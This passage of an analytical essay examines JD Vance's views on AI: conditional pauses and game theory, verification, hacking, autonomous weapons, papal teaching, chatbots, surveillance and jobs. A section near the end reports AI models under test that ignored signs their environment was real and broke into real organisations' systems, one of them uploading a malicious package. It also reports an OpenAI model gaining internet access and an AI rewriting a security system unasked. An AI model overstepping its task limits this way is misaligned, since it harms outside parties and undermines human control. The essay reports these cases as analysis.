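After raising the fear of Chinese AI, Vance changed the subject to the Pope, whom he had met privately that day. He said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the changes AI would bring, at least not on a full scale, but he thought the Catholic Church was. One of his prayers for Leo's papacy, he said, was that the new Pope would recognise the challenge. He returned to this theme a year later. A news report reposted by the blogger intuitivefred888 (2026) quotes him saying he was glad the Pope had named himself after Leo XIII, who led the Church in the industrial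 age. "If we make it through this successfully," he said, the Church's moral leadership would be a large part of the reason.

It's hard to tell what this means for a pause. A pope can persuade people that some things are wrong to build, and perhaps give two suspicious governments a respectable reason to talk. The Vatican mediated a territorial dispute between Argentina and Chile that ended in a treaty in 1984. But both countries were Catholic, and the Vatican had no diplomatic relations with Beijing when Vance spoke. Moral authority also wouldn't settle the doubt Vance had just raised, because a Chinese promise to the Pope would be no easier to check than one to Washington.

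### Two ways to see the race

A conditional pause is a halt that one country makes only if its rivals halt too. Whether a government should want one depends on what it would do if its rival stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, has two standard models for this. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters at first. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. Higher is better.

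In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the other side does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States gets a higher payoff by racing, whether China pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both paused. A promise to pause gives little assurance, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word.

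In the stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if the other stops. The name comes from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a hare:

| Stag hunt | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China races, the United States should still race. But if China pauses, the United States now gets 4 by pausing and only 3 by racing. Both sides can rationally pause or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

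The two tables differ only in how racing alone compares with stopping together. In a normal arms race the country that gets ahead is safer, so the prisoner's dilemma is the natural model. AI 2027 gives a reason to doubt that this model fits AI. In its race ending, the United States beats China and everyone dies anyway. A government that believed this outcome was likely would not want to race against an opponent who had stopped. So both how a government should see the race and the value of a conditional pause depend on how seriously it takes the risk of losing control of AI.

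Vance's words fit both tables. He talked about America pausing while China raced, which is the worst outcome for America in each, and "enslaved" conveys how bad he thought it would be. The tables differ in what he would want if China stopped, and he didn't say. Anyone who calls him open to a conditional pause is assuming that he sees a stag hunt. His "because" is weak evidence that he does, since only in the stag hunt should his choice depend on China's. But it is one word in an unscripted answer, and someone who sees a prisoner's dilemma would be just as afraid of pausing alone.

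### Why checking matters so much

If the stag hunt is the right model and Washington thinks there is a probability *p* that China will really stop, pausing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Pausing is better when *p* is more than one half. But Vance would surely score enslavement to Chinese AI lower than 1. If that payoff is −10 and the others stay the same, the United States should pause only if it is more than about 92% sure that China will stop. An American who fears Chinese domination that much can sincerely want both countries to stop and still refuse any agreement without very good inspections.

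Inspections alone don't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a government that knew for certain that its rival had stopped would still do better by racing. They help only if getting caught leaves a cheater worse off. For example, the agreement might let each side start again as soon as it catches the other cheating. A cheater then gets 4 if nobody notices and roughly 2 if the other side catches it early. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is below one half. With reliable inspections and a quick response, two governments may do better by stopping, even if each would most like to win alone.

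Without inspections, both models probably end in a race, and outsiders can't tell whether a government wants a mutual halt or would never accept one. With good inspections, they could tell by whether the government signed an agreement to stop, since it could no longer use the lack of inspections as an excuse to refuse.

AI 2027, the scenario Vance had read, raises this problem. In the story, American diplomats ask in August 2027 whether the United States and China could halt research if someone found evidence of AI going rogue, and how anyone would monitor and enforce the halt. The AI Futures Project notes that big data centres are hard to miss and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point. In its scenario, China wants an arms control treaty because it knows it is losing the race, but its approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere" because the US government prefers to increase its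 lead. This offers one possible answer to the question Vance put to Douthat, since China in the story might well have paused. The scenario is fiction, and real Chinese leaders may think differently, but Vance didn't mention this possibility.

Inspectors would face problems that the nuclear comparison leaves out. They could measure a data centre's electricity use and count its chips, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving ordinary customers. They would need a way to learn what the chips were computing without learning commercial and military secrets. Work on better algorithms would be even harder to control, because a few people can do it with far less equipment. China could also keep stealing from American companies, and Lifland and colleagues expect that if those companies soon train AI able to replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal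 the method for training it, and maybe the model itself. But the risk of theft is also a reason to pause, since a country that pauses at least stops producing new models for its rival to steal.

If AI is speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, a country that cheats on a pause for a month before anyone notices gains less than two months of ordinary progress. At Agent-4's pace of a year of progress every week, it would gain about four years. Inspections that would be good enough now might therefore be useless later, and a government that waits to negotiate until AI is visibly out of control may find that no deal is safe to sign.

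In June 2026 Vance defended a new agreement with Iran, whose government he distrusts, in *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, a conversation with Douthat. He said he had been involved in the negotiations from the beginning. "People break contracts," he said, adding that a big part of the work was verifying that Iran kept its promises, including its promise to destroy its highly enriched uranium. Iran would get economic benefits only if its behaviour changed. Vance evidently doesn't think a rival must be trustworthy for America to make a deal with it.

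He also explained why he thought this deal could work, but his reasons don't apply well to China. Iran was at its weakest, he said, with its conventional forces largely destroyed and its nuclear sites under rubble, and the United States controlled the sanctions that Iran wanted lifted. China has no such weakness in AI, and America would have to stop work on its own best models. Uranium is also easier to find and destroy than knowledge of how to train a model. The Iran deal shows that he accepts the logic of a verified, conditional agreement, but not whether he thinks one about AI is possible.

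### Staying ahead of China

Vance sounded less hesitant in an interview with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, reported by Blaze News. He compared AI with the weapons of the American Revolution and said he didn't want the country to meet China on a future battlefield with muskets while the Chinese had M-16 rifles. "It's full pedal to the metal, Glenn," he said, and he rejected Europe's approach to regulation. It's unclear whether this interview came before or after the one in Rome, so it can't show that he changed his mind. Beck doesn't seem to have asked him in that exchange what he would do if China also agreed to pause.

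In Kansas on 14 September 2026, when Vance made his "Trojan horse" remark, reporters asked him about calls over the previous weekend to pause AI. IANS noted that he did not explicitly endorse a pause. He attributed to Trump the view that China was in a "long-term AI race against the United States", and he wanted America to "stay ahead of the curve". Asked whether Americans should be frightened, he said the administration wanted to stay on top of the risks.

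This is further from a conditional pause than his answer in Rome. In 2025 he didn't know what China would choose and might need to find out. By September 2026 he described the race as a settled fact and didn't address Amodei's recent suggestion of agreements with authoritarian governments. But Douthat had asked about AI getting out of control, while the Kansas reporters asked about proposals under discussion that week. Vance could refuse to slow down now and still be willing to stop in an emergency.

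Wanting to stay ahead is also compatible with a conditional pause. If both countries stopped training better models, the leader would keep its lead. A vice president who cared only about America's lead could therefore see some appeal in a mutual halt, and China would have more reason to object. This holds only if the lead lasts through the halt. China could, for example, use the time to build more chip factories and then restart with more computing power than before. An agreement that preserved America's lead would have to limit chips as well as models, and China would be less likely to sign it.

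After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, Voice of America reported in November.

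None of this amounts to a pause. A channel for incidents could be valuable if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid and its makers wanted to explain quickly that they hadn't ordered an attack. But Washington couldn't use it to check whether a Chinese laboratory had stopped training a model. The promise about military decisions is even harder to check, because an inspector can't tell by looking at a missile whether a person or a program chose the target.

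The talks weaken the case that it is pointless even to ask the Chinese, which is one way to read Vance's answer in Rome. Both governments have now said, at least in general terms, that they want some limits, and Trump joined in within about two months of calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax. General statements are easy to make, though, and either government might be making them to look responsible while it builds AI as fast as it can. It is unclear whether Vance took part in the September or November talks, or whether he has urged Trump to ask Xi the question he put to Douthat.

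## The dangers Vance names and the ones he dismisses

In Rome, Vance said he didn't know whether America could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Sixteen months later, he confidently told reporters that machines would not take over. He has been much more willing to name other dangers. In between, he warned about AI that helps hackers, software that decides whom to kill, chatbots that crowd out friends and spouses, and scoring systems that punish people for how they live.

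### "Skynet" and the hackers

Vance dismissed the idea of an AI takeover on 29 September 2026, after Trump's White House lunch with technology executives. He complained of "doomerism", a mocking word for the belief that AI will probably end in catastrophe. He said a lot of Americans hear about AI and think of Skynet from the *Terminator* films, with machines seizing the country's nuclear weapons and robots running around killing people. "And that's just not gonna happen," he said twice, according to IANS.

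He gave no reason in that account. One good reason to doubt the film's plot is that people have chosen to keep computers away from the launch decision. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any use of nuclear weapons. But they did so because they took the danger seriously, so their agreement hardly shows that the worry was silly.

Vance said developers might not be careful enough to build products that work and "don't hurt people". He called hacking "the most obvious negative use case" of frontier models so far. TheWrap reported that Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed him in April, had found flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in the Linux kernel, which runs on many of the world's servers.

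Vance added that companies had trained the models to be good at breaking into systems. But when Anthropic announced Mythos, it said it had not trained the model specifically to do this, and that the skill had come with general improvement at writing and understanding code. If that's right, the danger is hard to remove, because even a company that leaves hacking out of the training can't easily build a model that programs very well but misses the mistakes in other people's code.

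Vance answered that "the best weapon against cyber offense is good cyber defense", and he thought the companies exposed to such attacks were well placed to develop it. That may be true of a big bank, but the small-town hospitals and water plants he had worried about in April don't write their own software and have to wait for others to fix it.

### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

Two weeks earlier, Vance had scolded AI companies on the All-In podcast, which Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks co-hosts. The CBN News headline made his remarks sound like a warning to the public about a Frankenstein. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), published on 16 September, quotes him at the greatest length. Vance asked why people at the frontier of AI were "throwing up their hands", announcing that they had built Frankenstein and proposing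 "a one-world governance structure for artificial intelligence" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. If it was too late for that, he said, they should build defences and give them to the companies that needed them.

Vance uses "Frankenstein" to paraphrase what the laboratories say about their own work, and he never says whether he thinks anyone has built such a thing. In Mary Shelley's novel, the creature escapes its maker's control. The only danger Vance describes in the passage is a more ordinary one, a "cyber hacking tool" that had come out of Anthropic's newest models and that criminals might misuse.

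If Vance meant his advice to stop literally, it goes further than anything Dario Amodei had proposed that week. Amodei wanted the companies to slow down together, while Vance told each company to stop and objected to the kind of agreement that might let them all do it. He probably meant the advice as a rebuke, since he also told reporters in Kansas the same week that America had to stay ahead of China, which would be difficult if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped. His phrase "one-world governance" was unfair to Amodei, who had suggested agreements between governments, not a world authority.

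Vance was kinder about Amodei's motives. He said everybody he knew told him that Amodei was "very earnest" and that his proposals were "not about regulatory capture". Vance was passing on other people's opinion, but he didn't dispute it, and he said this within about two days of his "Trojan horse" remark. In June he had offered another explanation for AI executives' gloomy predictions. In an interview with Steven Bartlett for the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he called them "a form of viral marketing", reasoning that if people are scared of a product, it must really work (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026).

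The marketing theory plausibly explains why a chief executive would predict that his software will soon do everyone's job. But by the time Vance spoke on All-In, several companies had admitted that their models broke into other people's computers. Marketing is a weaker explanation for those admissions, which may advertise the models' skill but also expose the companies to lawsuits and export controls.

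Vance had a better point about defence. He said companies were "desperate" for protection against Anthropic's hacking tool and were "being denied access to it". A hospital is at a disadvantage if it can't use a model that its attackers may soon have. But a model that helps defenders find and fix vulnerabilities also helps attackers find them, and a company that gives it to everyone who asks will give it to some attackers. The administration had accepted this in June, when Trump's order reserved early access for trusted partners. Its export controls also helped take Mythos offline that month, so both the administration and Anthropic had kept the tool from people who wanted it.

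### Who decides to kill

Vance warned about AI in warfare at the Air Force Academy's graduation in Colorado Springs on 28 May 2026. He told the new officers that AI "will inevitably change warfare" and had already done so during their four years there (KOAA, 2026). He asked them to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker" (Air Force Times, 2026). If future wars were to live up to their ancestors' moral values, he said, "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines" (PBS, 2026).

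Vance still wanted the air force to be lethal. In the same speech, he called American lethality "amazing and necessary" and told the graduates to make it coexist with "our heart and our conscience" (The Gazette, 2026).

A human can make a life-and-death decision in several senses. An officer might approve each target. He might approve a mission and keep the power to call it off, while software picks the targets. Or he might switch on a ship's defensive gun, which then shoots at incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could cover all three. Vance's sentence sounds stricter, but he didn't say which arrangements he would forbid.

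The difficult cases involve speed. Suppose software proposes 80 targets in an hour and an officer approves them all, at 45 seconds each. He has formally made 80 decisions but has had time to check very little. Vance's appeal to the officers' pride could help here, because an officer protective of his authority to decide will sometimes refuse to be hurried. But a lieutenant's superiors and the officials who buy the software decide how many targets the system sends him and how much time he gets.

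Those officials had quarrelled with Anthropic over almost the same question three months earlier. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either, but that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces may lawfully use a product. The government then cut Anthropic off from federal contracts. One can agree with the Pentagon that elected officials should set such limits, and Vance's distrust of AI companies gives him a reason to. The government would then be responsible for writing the limits down.

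### What Pope Leo asked for

At the academy, Vance echoed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, that Leo XIV had presented three days earlier. Leo signed it on 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII signed his letter on the rights of workers in the industrial age. At the presentation, Leo said that AI needed to be "disarmed" and that he had deliberately chosen such a strong word.

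Some of what Pope Leo wanted has to come from governments. Merchant, Rennan and Nawaz, in a report for PBS NewsHour, quote his requirements, which include "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight" and a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility. He also asked for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in war. Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about Leo, told the programme that the Pope was calling for regulation, and contrasted this with Vance's Paris speech. Hale added that Leo considered AI inevitable and was looking for companies to work with. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation.

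Vance responded to Pope Leo's new encyclical warmly and in general terms. At a briefing on 19 May, before its publication, he said he expected a "very, very important document" and thought he would agree with some of its insights and perhaps not with others. A week later he told NBC News that he had read "bits and pieces", which sounded "very profound". He said that the principles of morality never change but that people have to apply them differently as the world changes. Scanlon (2026) reports both sets of remarks in *Vance says Pope Leo’s new encyclical ‘sounds very profound’*, an article for the Catholic news agency OSV News.

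Vance was most specific about just war theory, the conditions under which the Church has held that a war can be justified. Leo called the theory "now outdated", partly because of AI. Vance welcomed the rethink and said that new technology meant "you have to update 'just war' doctrine". An update could make war easier or harder to justify, and Leo clearly wanted it to be harder. He wrote that force always has disastrous consequences for civilians and that humanity has better tools, such as diplomacy. Vance had invoked the same theory in April during a public argument over the war in Iran, which Leo opposed, and the chairman of the American bishops' doctrine committee had responded with a statement defending the Church's teaching. Vance might welcome a new version of the doctrine for reasons quite different from Leo's.

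In Rome a year earlier, Vance had looked to the Church for moral leadership on AI. Leo offered it, and wrote that it was "not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract". Vance repeated Leo's ethical message to the Air Force graduates, but in the remarks that Scanlon reports, he didn't take up Leo's request for laws and independent oversight.

### Chatbots, marriage and "spiritual dark energy"

Vance was already worried about AI's effect on private life in his May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat. He thought it could be "profoundly dark and negative" for young people who were already dating less and spending more time alone. He imagined millions of American teenagers talking to chatbots designed to hook them, and feared they would then find other people disappointing because, unlike chatbots, "human beings have wants and needs."

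This is one of his better-developed warnings, because he explains how the harm would come about. The chatbot keeps the customer talking, as its makers want, and the customer gradually loses patience with friends who are tired or want to talk about themselves. This doesn't require a criminal or a malfunction. But a shy teenager might practise on a chatbot and then find it easier to talk to people, so the effect probably differs from person to person.

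Vance returned to the subject in autumn 2025, after Sam Altman decided to let ChatGPT write erotica. In an interview with the conservative channel Newsmax, he objected to AI that produced "increasingly weird porn". He also said that AI was "still in many cases very dumb", according to The Daily Beast's *JD Vance Slams ChatGPT’s ‘Weird Porn’ Venture*.

By September 2026 his language had become religious. On Bryce Crawford's Christian podcast, in a conversation that also touched on the Antichrist, he said some AI companies gave him a feeling of "really, really weird spiritual dark energy". His example was a "burial ceremony" for a retired AI model, which made him very uncomfortable. He also called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Axios thought the burial might be a funeral that fans held in 2025 for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in which case Vance blamed the companies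 for something their customers did.

In the context of the whole conversation, the phrase sounds less like a verdict on AI. The Free Press Journal reported that Vance told Crawford he had also felt "a very dark spiritual energy" at Gettysburg, the Civil War battlefield, and that remarks in meetings with world leaders had set off "every spiritual alarm bell" in his body. He may well have meant all of this literally. In June he had told Bartlett that he believed in mystical experiences and had talked to people who took part in exorcisms.

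Vance may object to marital advice from a machine partly because he dislikes advice from strangers. He told Bartlett that he had tried therapy a couple of times and found it too uncomfortable, and that it seemed to encourage him to blame his past. A couple who can't afford a counsellor might still get something useful from a chatbot. But a program that is given only one side of a quarrel and is built to please will tend to agree with whoever is typing, which would be a secular reason to distrust its advice.

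### Surveillance and bias

In the June interview with Bartlett, Vance said that surveillance "scares me a lot", after quoting a friend's line that AI is "fundamentally a communist technology". He did not want "a social credit system that's powered by AI", meaning one that rewards or punishes people according to a score for their behaviour. He gave the example of a man unable to buy a beer because a technology executive has scored him with an algorithm that nobody understands. When he was asked in September about the risks of AI in general, he said that Americans "should not be scared", according to the headline on Sunil's report.

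With AI, this kind of control takes fewer people. The East German secret police had about 90,000 employees in 1989, and many more informers, to watch a country of about 16 million. They could open letters and record telephone calls, but people had to read the letters and listen to the recordings. Software can now do most of that work. The danger grows as the technology gets better and more reliable, so testing for faults would not remove it.

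The European Union's AI Act already bans something very close to Vance's example. It prohibits systems that score people on their behaviour or character when the scores lead to bad treatment in unrelated parts of life. The ban covers companies as well as governments. It took effect on 2 February 2025, nine days before Vance criticised European regulation in Paris.

Colorado also tried to deal with algorithms that nobody understands. Under its 2024 law, a company that used AI to turn someone down for a job or a loan would have to give its reasons and offer an appeal. That wouldn't help the man with the beer, but it addresses the same complaint in matters more important to most people. The Trump administration fought the law in court, though mainly over its rules on discrimination, and Vance may not have connected the law with that complaint.

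He has complained about political bias for longer, from the Google pictures of 2024 to his attack at Samford University on the secular and progressive makers of AI. He told Bartlett he would prefer something like the arrangement of the 1950s and 1960s, when, he said, Hollywood consulted religious leaders to make sure that films suited their members, with "nothing legal going on". But several states and cities had boards that could ban a film, and the studios had adopted their own code partly to keep the government from censoring them. His underlying complaint was that nothing now forces powerful people in technology to work with everyone else. Leo made a similar point when he wrote that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few", but he also wanted independent oversight.

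### When the models broke in by themselves

Most of these warnings fit easily under hacking, war, private life or politics. The break-ins of summer 2026 are harder to classify because they were failures of both security and control.

Anthropic disclosed four of these incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It had been testing how well Claude models could hack, and the models had been led to believe that their surroundings were simulated. A setup mistake connected them to the real internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

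Other AI companies had similar trouble. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Counting OpenAI's earlier break-in at Hugging Face, four AI companies had now had such incidents.

As security failures, these incidents fit what Vance said on 29 September. The victims' systems had vulnerabilities, and better defences would have prevented the break-ins regardless of why they happened. But he described the danger as models that "enable hackers", and no hackers were involved here, since nobody at Anthropic or Google wanted a stranger's computers broken into.

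The break-ins still fall well short of loss of control, because people had assigned the tasks and the companies were able to stop the models. The faulty setup explains part of what happened, since a human tester whose employer says that a target is fake will usually believe it. But it doesn't explain why the models kept going after they had seen signs that the target was real, when a careful tester would have stopped to ask. Four companies were involved, so one engineer's mistake can't account for the break-ins either.

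The incidents also show that a control failure doesn't have to look much like *Terminator*, in which Skynet sets out to kill people, commands nuclear missiles and builds robot soldiers. The models in these tests weren't hostile to anyone, but they treated the limits on their task as less important than completing it. Researchers who worry about loss of control mostly fear a far more capable system that behaves the same way, like the one in AI 2027, and someone who thinks Skynet is absurd can still find that believable.

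In Rome, Vance took seriously a question from Douthat that explicitly left out Skynet, so he had reason to know the difference. His remarks on 29 September therefore don't prove that he now dismisses the danger of losing control of AI. Even his sentence about careless developers is consistent with that danger, because most researchers expect loss of control to result from carelessness.

But Vance presented the dangers of AI as either a film plot or a faulty product, and the remedies he recommended only suit a faulty product. Product liability is a poor fit even for the mild cases of that summer, because the victims hadn't bought anything and a model under test isn't yet on sale. The victims would probably have to sue for negligence instead. Competition didn't prevent the break-ins either, since they happened at four competing companies.

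When Vance spoke, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been at the lunch, but it is not known whether he mentioned the pause to Vance. The voluntary accord Trump announced that day was partly a precaution against a small version of the danger Vance had just dismissed.

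### Which dangers come with a rule

For most of the dangers Vance has named, his public remarks contain advice or nothing.

| Danger | What Vance has recommended | A new law or binding rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with AI | Better defences, shared tools, competition, existing liability law | No |
| AI that its makers can't control | Companies that are building it should stop | No |
| Machines that decide whom to kill | Officers should guard their role | No |
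| Chatbots as companions | Moral leadership from the Church | No |
| AI advice on marriage | Nothing specific | No |
| Surveillance and social scoring | Nothing specific | No |
| Political bias and censorship | Unbiased American AI, and a law to protect free speech | Yes |

The free-speech law Vance asked for at Samford seems aimed at a future Democratic president at least as much as at the companies, so it might restrain officials more than it restrains AI.

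Naming a danger doesn't oblige anyone to propose a law against it. No sensible legislator would ban couples from asking a chatbot about their marriage, and customs or churches may do more about loneliness than Congress could. Every government also has some of the same policy gaps. In a passage about jobs, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how Vance's views might become policy. It quoted Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, who said that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for that problem.

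Surveillance is harder to control through social custom because people may not know it is happening. Parents can see that their teenager spends every evening with a chatbot, but a man turned away by his bank or local shop may never find out that a secret score was the reason. If every business buys the same scores, he can't go elsewhere.

A law on the break-ins would be even easier to write. Congress could require companies to test hacking models on computers with no connection to the internet, and to report any escape within a few days. Only companies with a model good enough to hack would have to comply, so the rule would do little to keep out start-ups. It would be somewhat inconvenient for the big laboratories but would barely slow them in the race with China. OpenAI has already cut live internet access from its frontier training. Vance could support such a rule without contradicting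 anything he has said about Trojan horses.

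## Jobs, wealth and power for workers

In 2025 Vance told workers they had little to fear from AI. By December 2026 he was warning that it could "turn us into wage slaves in our own country". Over that period, he shifted from blaming governments and globalisation for workers' troubles to asking who would get the wealth that AI creates. These positions conflict less than they seem to. Hardly any of the economic policies he has proposed deal with AI.

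### "A proud member of both tribes"

Vance first argued at length about AI and workers on 18 March 2025 at the American Dynamism Summit, a Washington conference run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A journalist had suggested that his Paris speech, in which he promised that AI would not replace workers, exposed a tension between "techno-optimists" and the "populist right" in Trump's coalition. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, Vance (2025) replied that he was "a proud member of both tribes" and that people overstated the tension.

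Vance argued that new technology raises wages by letting each worker produce more. Cheap labour does the reverse, because a company that can move its factory to a poor country, or hire immigrants for very little, has less reason to invent anything. He called cheap labour a "crutch" and then a "drug". He also said rich countries were wrong to think they could go on designing things after they stopped making them. China now builds more commercial ships than the rest of the world combined, and America builds about five a year. He said forty years of such policies had taken factories away from workers and held back inventors, so the two groups had "the same enemy". He offered both groups tariffs, less illegal immigration, cheaper energy, fewer regulations, and tax breaks for companies that buy equipment or build factories.

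One episode in American farming partly supports this. In 1964 the government ended the bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers on temporary contracts. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that growers responded by buying machines or changing crops, as Vance would predict, but that farm wages rose no faster in the states that had relied on these workers than in other states.

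AI also complicates the argument because employers can use it as cheap labour. If a program can answer customers' letters for a few cents each, a company might cut its staff instead of finding them better work. Vance said that technology should enhance the value of labour rather than supplant it, an idea he credited to Pope John Paul II, but he did not explain how to tell which of these a particular product would do.

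Even then, he had some worries about the future. He recalled a Silicon Valley dinner in 2016 or 2017 at which he said he worried that a rich economy might support people without middle-class jobs and still destroy something dignified about work. The head of a multibillion-dollar company told him that "digital, fully immersive gaming" would give those people a sense of purpose. Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to get out of there. He told the story for laughs, but it matters for what he could propose later, because someone who thinks work has a value beyond the pay won't be satisfied with a monthly government cheque for everyone AI puts out of a job.

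### Bank tellers and truck drivers

Vance's main evidence that AI would not simply replace people was the cash machine. In the 1970s, many feared it would put bank tellers out of work. He told the summit that more people now worked in customer service in finance than when the machine arrived, with better pay and more interesting tasks.

Bank tellers' jobs largely survived the cash machine, but many disappeared later. The economist James Bessen found that the number of tellers in an average city branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened 43% more of them in cities, which made up for most of the lost jobs. Then customers began banking on their phones and banks closed branches. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of American tellers fell by more than a third. Depending on the job, AI could take over part of the work, as the cash machine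 did, or remove customers' reason to come in, as the phone did.

In his interview with Ross Douthat in Rome two months later, Vance said mass job losses were not his main worry about AI, and he applied the same reasoning to truck drivers. He thought they might sleep more, spend less time staring at the highway and do more of the last mile of delivery, which would make them safer and better paid.

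Vance could be right if a driver stays in the truck. Suppose a delivery takes ten hours on the highway and two on local roads. If the driver rests while the truck drives itself, the company still has to pay someone for the whole trip. But the company would save money by sending the truck down the highway without a driver and having one meet it at each end. Each load would then need two hours of a driver's time instead of twelve. Freight would have to grow sixfold to keep every driver fully employed, and cheaper shipping is unlikely to increase it that much. A company called Aurora began running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston that same spring, though it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

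By contrast, Dario Amodei warned that month that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

### Leo XIII and the man with 35 mansions

By July 2026 Vance was talking less about whether AI would replace workers and more about who would benefit from it. In an interview that Hand quoted that month, Vance described a Christian "third way" between the hard free market and socialism. Hand identifies this as distributism, the idea that as many people as possible should own property that earns an income. Vance thought the tradition went back 2,000 years, while Hand dates it to *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter.

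Vance concluded from that letter that something was needed between child labour in factories and socialism. He said one step was to give workers "a sort of say in what's going on". He wanted ordinary people to have some control over what their children see and over the economic forces that AI releases. He also wanted them to know they wouldn't wake up unable to buy a home while "some other guy owns 35 mansions". He predicted that the country would get communism if all the new wealth went to one group.

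Leo XIII was more specific about what workers needed. He defended private property, but he also wrote that wages must be enough to live on, approved of workers' associations, and wanted the law to help more people become owners. He complained that a few very rich men had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself". That line may have influenced Vance's later phrase about wage slaves, although labour movements had long used the expression.

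A "say" for workers could take several forms. German workers elect up to half of a large company's supervisory board. Hollywood's writers won contractual limits on the studios' use of AI in 2023, after a nearly five-month strike. An employee with a few shares gets part of the profits but has almost no influence over what the company buys or whom it dismisses. Some of these arrangements would change how a company introduces AI more than others, and Vance did not choose among them in the remarks Hand quotes.

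Vance's prediction about communism is too simple. The revolutions in Russia and China came after wars had wrecked the existing governments, and America responded to the large fortunes of the late nineteenth century with antitrust laws and an income tax. But very unequal countries tend to produce angry politics, and Vance seems to have had an American example in mind too. In August 2026 he brought up Huey Long, the Louisiana senator who in 1934 proposed to cap large fortunes and guarantee every family an income. York (2026), in *JD Vance, Huey Long, and 2028*, found it striking that a Republican vice president would mention Long when describing what the administration was doing for the working class.

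### The Samford speech

Most of Vance's speech at Samford University on 1 December 2026 was about why Republicans had just lost the midterms. He said voters had not rejected Trump's principles but wanted faster results. Mitchell (2026), in *The Future of the Republican Party, According to Vance*, summarised his explanation as a voter revolt against politicians who break their promises. Vance called wealth inequality "a real problem" that Republicans "can no longer ignore", according to ABC News' *Vance's midterm postmortem* (2026). He also criticised conservatives for celebrating stories like his own, in which a poor boy pulls himself up by his bootstraps, "while ignoring those left behind".

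Vance said that about half of 30-year-olds in the 1960s were married and owned a home, compared with 12% today. AI can't have caused much of that decline, since most of it happened before chatbots were widely used. People also marry later, and factors other than AI affect house prices. But the decline explains why he expects young people to have little patience if AI makes other people rich.

When he turned to AI, Vance accepted that fears about jobs and foreign competitors were valid. But he thought they kept Americans from asking "who exactly all of this prosperity is supposed to be for", as Webindia123 quotes him. The wage-slave remark comes from the same speech, and Semblen credits its wording to USA Today and Geo News. Vance had said in Rome that he feared Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese AI, and he now feared something similar from an economy run by Americans.

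Vance then turned to speech, complaining about the secular, progressive people who build the leading models, with the "possible" exception of Elon Musk. Molloy (2026), in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, objected that Musk was the one who had been caught pushing his politics into a chatbot. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The episode undermines Vance's exception but supports his broader point, because it showed how easily someone inside a company can change what millions of people read.

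Vance's own example was a homeowner's security system, which he said Claude had rewritten so that it could no longer report an intruder's race or gender. He gave no further details. If Claude did this without being asked, the homeowner has reason to object to a program changing his property against his wishes, as well as to the politics of the change.

The free-speech law he requested could forbid officials from pressuring AI companies to suppress opinions, which would fit easily with the First Amendment. It could instead require companies to make their models politically neutral, which courts might see as the government dictating private speech. Only the neutrality requirement would do much about the worldview of the people who build the models.

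### Work without much bargaining power

Vance now makes three claims that need separate evidence: AI will not end work, its gains may be badly shared, and the government must choose whose interests it serves.

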